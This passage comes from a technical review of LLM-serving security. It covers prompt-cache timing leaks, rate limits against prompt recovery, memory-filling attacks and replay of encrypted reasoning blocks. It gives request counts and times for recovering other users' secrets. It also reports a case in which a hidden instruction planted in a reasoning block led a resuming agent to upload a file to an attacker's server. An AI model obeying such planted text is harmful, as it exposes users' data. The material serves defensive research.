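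An adaptive attacker who knew how Mirage worked had more success. With 20 measurements per guess on the smallest model, a classifier separated hits from misses with a score of 0.53, down from 0.96 without a defence. Yan and Zhang calculate from this that an attacker would need at least 17 delayed probes per bit of information. But the smallest model also had the weakest signal. On the 14-billion-parameter model, classifiers that used the gaps between tokens still scored 0.63, or only about four probes per bit by the same rough calculation.

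The results for the gaps are hard to explain. On Llama 3 8B, the gaps alone gave a score of 0.90 without Mirage and 0.53 with it, although Mirage does not change the gaps. Yan and Zhang attribute the drop to delayed hits and real misses occurring under the same load. They may occur under the same load, but that doesn't explain why the score fell when the gaps were unchanged.

The attacker can also spread guesses over time so that the score fades between them. This method succeeded 76.5 percent of the time in an idealised test that reset the score to zero before each guess, kept the victim's entry in the cache and removed the attacker's own traces. In a more realistic test, the attacker did no better than random guessing. Yan and Zhang argue that a real cache would delete the victim's entry during the long waits between guesses. This argument is weaker for services that store entries for many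 hours.

Mirage's default settings deliberately allow one guess without a delay. One guess reveals little about a random phrase but is enough to confirm a known document. An operator can delay the first guess too, but then every ordinary user who benefits from the shared text waits as if it were not cached.

Choosing whose requests to count together is also difficult. With a single count for all users, harmless requests from different people looked like an attack, and Mirage delayed 93 percent of them, from 25 to 87 milliseconds. Separate counts for each user removed these delays in a simulation, but they give an attacker one free guess per account. Yan and Zhang put anonymous users into a common count, which doesn't help against large numbers of accounts that look legitimate. If one measurement per guess were enough, 24,000 accounts, about as many as in Anthropic's February accusations,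 could test all 2,048 words on the wallet list at each of 11 positions.

### The cost of Mirage compared with isolation

On public text, which Mirage exempts, its median wait was within 1.5 percent of the unprotected server's. Separate caches lengthened the wait by 44 to 46 percent on the 14-billion-parameter model. For sensitive text, the result depended on how busy the server was. In this test, 64 users of Llama 3 8B shared one sensitive prefix:

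| Defence | Wait at 8 requests a second | Wait at 16 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 ms | 542 ms |
| Mirage | 91 ms | 611 ms |
| Separate caches | 88 ms | 1,858 ms |
| SafeKV | 88 ms | 1,777 ms |

At the lower rate, isolation added almost no overhead. At the higher rate, it overloaded the GPU by making it process the same prefix repeatedly, while Mirage only delayed replies that were already finished or under way. Mirage's advantage is therefore greatest on a busy server, where Pennas and colleagues found the timing leak to be weakest. The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters and ran on one GPU, so Mirage's advantage could be quite different on a large commercial service.

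### Keeping the customer's identity through a gateway

A gateway that separates its customers correctly at first can still mix them later. Suppose it labels Alice's request with her identity but, after an error from the provider, retries through code that drops the label. The provider then stores her prompt in a shared namespace, where Bob's requests can match it.

Sun and colleagues therefore propose a rule for the last step before the provider's cache. Every read and write must either use a separate provider account for each customer or carry a label that the gateway derives from the authenticated customer. The label is a keyed hash, like Addagada's salt, and the gateway ignores any value the customer supplies. The label must stay with the request through every retry, change of provider and further gateway. If the gateway cannot guarantee this, it must refuse the request.

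The researchers tested the routing on the five open-source gateways from their audit, using a local server that treated each provider key as a separate cache. With a shared key, Bob could read Alice's entry on all five gateways. With separate keys, he couldn't read it on any of them, and Alice could still reuse her own text. When the researchers made Bob's key fail, none of the gateways switched him to Alice's key.

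There is less evidence that the label works on a real service. Sun and colleagues tested it on one gateway, New API, connected to OpenAI. Bob read Alice's entry in all three trials where they shared a label and in all three where he forged hers. When the gateway assigned the labels, he got no hits in three trials, while Alice still got hits on her own text. The researchers consider the label weaker than separate accounts because OpenAI documented the field for grouping requests, not for controlling access.

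Refusing uncertain requests also makes the service less available. In a simulation of 50,000 request histories, many with deliberately introduced failures, the gateway never fell back to a weaker identity but refused about a sixth of the requests. A real gateway would presumably refuse fewer, since failures would be rarer.

### Sharing public text and separating the rest

The label doesn't have to apply from the first token, because a match on a coding agent's public instructions reveals almost nothing. Sun and colleagues propose sharing only public text that the operator has registered, and adding the label before the first private token. Conversation history, tool results and details such as folder names count as private.

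The savings were estimated by replaying 5,713 requests from public chatbot conversations behind the instructions of five agents. Compared with full sharing, processing the prompts cost 1.7 to 2.5 percent more with the split and 2.29 to 3.14 times as much with full separation. In the price model, reading a token from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price and storing one costs 1.25 times the normal price. Processing 5,000 tokens of instructions for a new customer therefore costs as much as 500 ordinary tokens if the instructions are already in a shared cache, and as much as 6,250 if the provider has to store them again.

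These prices are modelled rather than taken from actual bills. The sample averaged fewer than two requests per conversation. Someone who uses an agent all day would reuse their own cached copy many times, so full separation would probably cost them less than these figures suggest.

Addagada independently proposes the same kind of split and estimates its effect on waiting time by extrapolating from other measurements. For 2,000 shared tokens followed by 119 private ones, the service would process eight blocks instead of 133. The estimated wait is 41.2 milliseconds, compared with 32.8 for a full cache hit and 149.6 for a miss, so the split would keep 93 percent of the time a full hit saves. vLLM's salt does not support this split because the salt always applies from the first block.

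If a service reports cached tokens in blocks of 128 and the split between shared and private text falls in the middle of a block, a match on that block can reveal private tokens. The operator also has to classify the text correctly. This is easier than SafeKV's task because the operator can go by where the text came from, but a customer's name in a supposedly public template would still be exposed. The shared text also has to actually be public, because anyone who can reproduce it can detect it, so a company that wants to keep its system prompt secret from other customers can't put it there.

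Some gateways have no suitable field for the label and would have to put it in the prompt. In local tests, this added about 17 to 24 tokens and reduced correct answers from 100 out of 100 to 79 with one version of the label and 85 with another. A small test on a closed commercial model found no loss caused by the label.

### Whether hiding a cache hit is enough

Yan and Zhang argue that isolation wastes computation. Since the attacker sees only how long a reply takes, they say, a convincing delay protects as well as processing the text again and leaves the GPU free for other work. Sun and colleagues consider customers separate only if the cache enforces their identities. They classify measures such as delays, limits on guessing and detectors of sensitive text as ways to make an attack harder.

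The disagreement comes largely from different assumptions about what the attacker can see. Mirage hides timing, but Sun and colleagues also consider cached-token counts, prices, error messages and quotas. Most large model providers report cached tokens, so a delay alone can't stop the leak for their direct customers or for gateway users who receive the counts. Yan and Zhang's argument is stronger for a chatbot that shows users only the reply text. Even there, Mirage's default settings allow the first guess, and its protection against an attacker with many accounts depends on how the operator counts them.

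Yan and Zhang's overhead comparison also omits the most relevant alternative, a cache that shares registered public text and separates the rest. They compared Mirage with SafeKV and with separate caches for all text. If Sun and colleagues' estimate is right, sharing only the registered public text removes most of the overhead without exposing private text to an attacker's first guess.

Mirage would still save computation when many people legitimately use the same private document, such as several doctors reading one patient record. A hospital could instead give one cache label to everyone who is allowed to see the record, so that they could reuse the cached computation and nobody else could. The doctors could then detect each other's questions through the cache. If that matters, the hospital could keep only the record under the shared label and put each doctor's questions under a separate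 one.

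## What rate limits and session design prevent

Recovering a prompt through a shared cache takes many requests, so a rate limit could prevent it even if customers share the cache. This depends on how long the search takes and how long the victim's entry stays in the cache.

### How long a recovery takes under a limit

The KeyPooling study by Sun and colleagues gives a formula for the number of requests. For a secret with n positions and α candidates at each, the attacker sends

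attack requests = n × (3α + 4)

Testing each candidate word takes three requests, and each word position takes four more for checks. Repeating everything without the victim, as a control, doubles the total, and storing the victim's text adds two requests. Recovering eight words live from lists of four therefore took 258 requests, 128 of them in the attack itself. Recovering eight words from a list of 2,048 would take 98,370 requests.

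At 60 requests a minute, 258 requests take about 4 minutes and 98,370 take about 27 hours. The victim's entry has to survive only the attack itself, not the control. The table gives the time for that part at 60 requests a minute and at the lowest and highest standard limits that Anthropic lists for its models:

| Secret | Attack requests | At 60 a minute | At 1,000 | At 13,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
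| Eight words, four candidates each | 128 | 2 minutes | 8 seconds | under 1 second |
| A 32-character key of letters and digits | 6,080 | 1.7 hours | 6 minutes | 28 seconds |
| Eight words, 2,048 candidates each | 49,184 | 13.7 hours | 49 minutes | 4 minutes |
| A valid 12-word wallet phrase | 68,016 | 18.9 hours | 68 minutes | 5 minutes |

These times include only the delay from the rate limit. The attacker also has to wait for the replies at one position before starting the next. The live recovery took 54 seconds in total.

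At 60 requests a minute, the four-candidate search fits within Anthropic's default cache lifetime of five minutes, but the 2,048-candidate search takes longer than even the 12 hours that OpenAI guarantees at its higher price. At 1,000 requests a minute, the larger search fits within the one-hour lifetime that Anthropic offers for twice the normal input price, and at 13,000 it fits within five minutes. Commercial rate limits are therefore too high to stop these searches without other defences. The comparison only gives a sense of scale, because the live recovery used a Grok model through a gateway, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI shares caches between organisations.

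Token limits can be stricter than request limits. The probes averaged about 1,150 tokens, so a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute would allow about 1,750 probes a minute if every token counted. OpenAI counts cached tokens, but Anthropic doesn't count cache reads. Most probes in the live recovery came almost entirely from the cache, so a limit like Anthropic's would barely slow them. Google also limits requests per day for its Gemini service. A daily limit of 10,000, for example, would spread the 98,370 requests over ten days.

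### More accounts or better guesses

An attacker with ten accounts, each allowed 60 requests a minute, could send the 98,370 requests in under three hours. All ten accounts would have to share a cache, as they might if a gateway sent their requests under a single provider key.

Better guesses help much more. If an attacker tests 20 likely words at each position instead of all 2,048, and the right word is always among the 20, the total falls to 1,026 requests, which take 17 minutes from a single account. Testing the full list that fast would require 96 accounts.

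A low rate limit combined with a short lifetime restricts the attacker. At 60 requests a minute and a five-minute lifetime, the attacker can test at most 11 candidates at each of eight positions. A 30-minute lifetime raises this to 73. Neither combination prevents the attacker from checking for a known document, because that takes only one request.

### Why a rate limit is not a security boundary

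Sun and colleagues list rate limits, along with routing and cost, among the conditions that determine whether token-by-token recovery is feasible, but they don't count them as security controls. They define two customers as separate only if nothing one can observe depends on what the other has sent. Under a rate limit, one customer's reply still depends on the other's prompt, although the customer can send fewer requests. They would accept a rate limit as part of the separation only if the service enforced it as a security guarantee.

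Ordinary rate limits don't provide this kind of guarantee, because they can increase. Anthropic raises them automatically as an organisation builds up a history of use, and customers can request higher ones, so a search that takes too long under current limits may later become practical.

Limits can still make large attacks harder to organise. New organisations may start below Anthropic's standard limits, partly to prevent fraud, and a sudden rise in traffic can trigger errors. Spending limits are a weaker obstacle. The 98,370 requests contain about 113 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, they would cost around $113, which is below the $500 a month that Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows.

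### Limits per account and per entity

Request counts are also a poor measure of how much a customer slows others down, so a cap on requests can restrict an ineffective attack before an effective one. In the Fill and Squeeze experiments on Qwen3-8B, an older attack sent 4,613 requests per run without delaying other users' first tokens. The strongest version of Fill and Squeeze raised the average wait to 36 seconds with 73 requests.

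Wang and colleagues write that limiting an account's requests, or how many it can run at once, only slows an attacker who uses several identities to fill a server's memory. A quota on stored keys and values can prevent the attack if it applies to the entity that controls the accounts. Suppose a server can store 100,000 tokens and each account may occupy 20,000. Five accounts can fill the memory, but if the quota covers all five together, they can occupy only a fifth of it.

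The quota has to be low enough that one entity can't fill the memory alone. It would probably have to be even lower during busy periods. In this example, if other customers already occupied 80,000 tokens, an attacker would need only 20,000 more to fill the server. The service also has to work out which accounts belong together, as monitors must when an attacker spreads a harmful task over many accounts. Wang and colleagues add that a strict cap on reply length would prevent the long replies that the attacker uses to fill the memory. They leave larger tests of defences to future work.

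When an app's users share the developer's rate limit, one user can block the others by exhausting it, because their requests then return errors. Anthropic lets an organisation set a lower limit for each workspace so that one workspace can't use up the whole allowance. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI limits an app's individual users, so a developer may overlook one who sends 60 probes a minute, which is only 1.5 percent of an allowance of 4,000 requests a minute.

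Rate limits can at most slow a network observer's preparation, because the observer sends no requests during the attack. Whisper Leak used recordings of about 21,700 conversations for each model, which would take six hours to collect at 60 a minute. An observer can collect such recordings in advance and does not depend on a cache entry that could be lost in the meantime.

### What the remaining allowance may reveal

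A token limit can in principle reveal a cache hit. Anthropic's responses include the number of input tokens the customer has left, rounded to the nearest thousand. Starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic stopped counting cache reads against this allowance. If a customer with 2,000,000 tokens left sends a 5,000-token prompt and none of it is cached, the response should show about 1,995,000 remaining. If 4,900 of those tokens came from the cache, it should still show 2,000,000. At OpenAI, the allowance would fall by the same amount in both cases.

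The published rules suggest that this leak is possible, but nobody appears to have demonstrated it on a live service. Sun and colleagues say quotas can reveal cache reuse and include them in a simulation, but their live tests used cached-token counts. The signal could also be hard to read. An allowance of 2 million tokens a minute refills at about 33,000 tokens a second, so it replaces 5,000 tokens in 0.15 seconds. Anthropic also estimates a request's tokens at the start and corrects the figure during processing, so the response might show an allowance based on the estimate.

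Anthropic's direct customers would learn nothing new this way, since each response already includes the number of cached tokens. The leak would matter more on a gateway that hides those counts but passes on the remaining allowance. If the allowance belonged to the gateway's account with the provider, it would also fall whenever other customers sent requests, which would reveal how busy they were.

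### How long a session's text stays in the cache

When OpenAI introduced prompt caching, it typically cleared entries after 5 to 10 minutes without use and always within an hour. For its newer models, the minimum lifetime is now 30 minutes and the maximum is 24 hours. Customers can't clear the cache themselves, so someone who sends a confidential document by mistake has to wait for the entry to expire.

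A longer cache lifetime gives an attacker more time to search. Shortening it makes a hit harder to get, but a hit then narrows down when the text was used. With a five-minute lifetime, for example, a hit suggests that someone used the text in the last few minutes.

A cache hit restarts an entry's expiration timer, so an attacker's probes could keep the text they match from expiring. They presumably would not renew the unknown text that follows, because they don't match it. That text stays cached if the victim keeps using it, as an agent does when it resends the whole conversation at every step.

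Developers can also keep private text out of the cache. On OpenAI's newer models, they can mark where storage should end, for instance after an app's standing instructions. The service then processes the user's question without storing it, so other users can't find it by probing the cache. In a long conversation, this loses much of the benefit of caching because the model must reprocess the unstored messages at every turn. Anthropic normally caches only on request, but it keeps caching on in Managed Agents, a separate product.

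### Session boundaries, routing and streaming

Restricting who shares a cache reduces the number of people who can probe it. OpenAI allows a separate cache key for each session, which would help if several people use one login, but a new session then can't reuse anything cached in earlier ones. These restrictions don't hinder a network observer or a customer who fills shared memory.

How a service routes requests to machines can help or hinder an attacker. OpenAI routes them partly by a hash of the prompt's first tokens, so that similar requests reach the same cache. Where customers share a cache, this would also tend to send an attacker's probe to the machine that holds the victim's entry. If a service instead assigned each session to a machine regardless of its text, the attacker would reach that machine only by chance. Once there, however, the attacker would benefit from staying, because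 a single reply from another machine can interrupt a long prompt recovery. Staying on one machine would also help an attacker who is trying to slow a server by filling its memory, since the attacker's own delays would reflect that server's memory use.

Load balancing may restrict probing more than the official rate limit does. OpenAI warns that traffic above 15 requests a minute can overflow to other machines. If those machines lack the cache entry, a correct guess would look like a miss. An attacker who stays at 15 requests a minute can send 21,600 probes in the entry's maximum lifetime of 24 hours, less than half the 49,184 needed for eight words from the long list.

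If a service buffers each reply until it is complete, a network observer learns little more than the total reply time. According to Wang and colleagues, buffering also removes the signal that Fill and Squeeze uses to estimate memory use, leaving the attacker with a less efficient attack. In principle, buffering does little to hide cache hits, because an attacker can request a one-token reply, whose total time is almost entirely queueing and prefill.

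### Reasoning blocks that worked in other sessions

Some services have customers store part of a session's state. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers hide this text, partly so that competitors can't train on it. A stateless service would lose the reasoning between turns, so the provider encrypts it and returns it to the customer's software, which sends it back with the next request. Encryption prevents the customer from reading or changing the reasoning, but doesn't by itself prevent its use in a different session.

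In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green reported that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted encrypted reasoning blocks from other sessions and even other accounts. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number. When he sent the encrypted block in a new session under a different account, the model produced the same number. Green concluded that each provider probably used a single key for all its customers.

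*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) showed that this flaw could expose the hidden text, because less protected models could write out reasoning from stronger models by the same provider. This worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July 2026, though not for every pair of models. The researchers had no original text to check the output against, but the output's length usually matched the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported.

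The flaw also exposed other people's secrets, because developers often publish records of their agents' work with the encrypted blocks still in them. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks from 6,708 public sessions and found sensitive information in 328 of the sessions (4.9 percent). The blocks from real users' sessions, as opposed to benchmark tests, contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. A language model classified items as sensitive, so the totals are approximate. Of the 704 sensitive items from real users, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some leaks occurred when users asked an agent to remove secrets from a session and the model listed them in its hidden reasoning.

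A rate limit would have offered little protection. At one request per block and 1,000 requests a minute, an attacker could process all 315,320 blocks in just over five hours, and published records don't expire after a few minutes as cache entries do. An attacker could also exploit the flaw by publishing a session with a hidden instruction in one of its blocks. A model that continued the session could then treat the instruction as its own earlier reasoning. In one test, an agent that resumed such a session uploaded a file to a server the attacker had chosen.

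The proposed fix is to tie each block to its user and conversation, so the service rejects it anywhere else. Adding a fingerprint of all earlier messages would be stricter, but could invalidate legitimate blocks when an app shortens a long conversation or switches models. The provider could instead store the reasoning and give the customer only a random reference number, but this requires more storage. None of these measures would stop customers from trying to extract reasoning within the original session, because the model has to read it there.

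Green had also recommended that blocks not work across sessions or accounts. OpenAI told him it could not reproduce his report, and Anthropic saw no security implications in replayed blocks or side channels. After Panfilov and colleagues reported their results, the providers introduced countermeasures, and by August 2026 the original attacks no longer worked. Blocks may still work outside their original sessions, since training the weaker models to refuse would also have stopped these attacks.

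Green also found that the length of the reasoning can leak information, which tying blocks to sessions would not prevent. Suppose an app's instructions contain a secret that the model must not reveal. A user can set a task that requires much more reasoning if one bit of the secret is 1 than if it is 0. The visible answer is the same either way, but the extra reasoning increases the size of the block, the number of reasoning tokens and the response time. Green tested this on an eight-bit secret with ten trials per bit, and reports that he could extract secrets from an application's instructions, though not the providers' own system prompts.

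At ten trials per bit, a secret of 20 eight-bit characters would take 1,600 requests, or 27 minutes at 60 a minute. The attacker has no deadline, because the secret stays in the app's instructions and doesn't depend on a cache entry. Separate caches and buffered replies don't help, since the attacker needs only the total response time. Green suggests a model could check whether a request is allowed before reasoning about it, but points out that this check often requires reasoning too.
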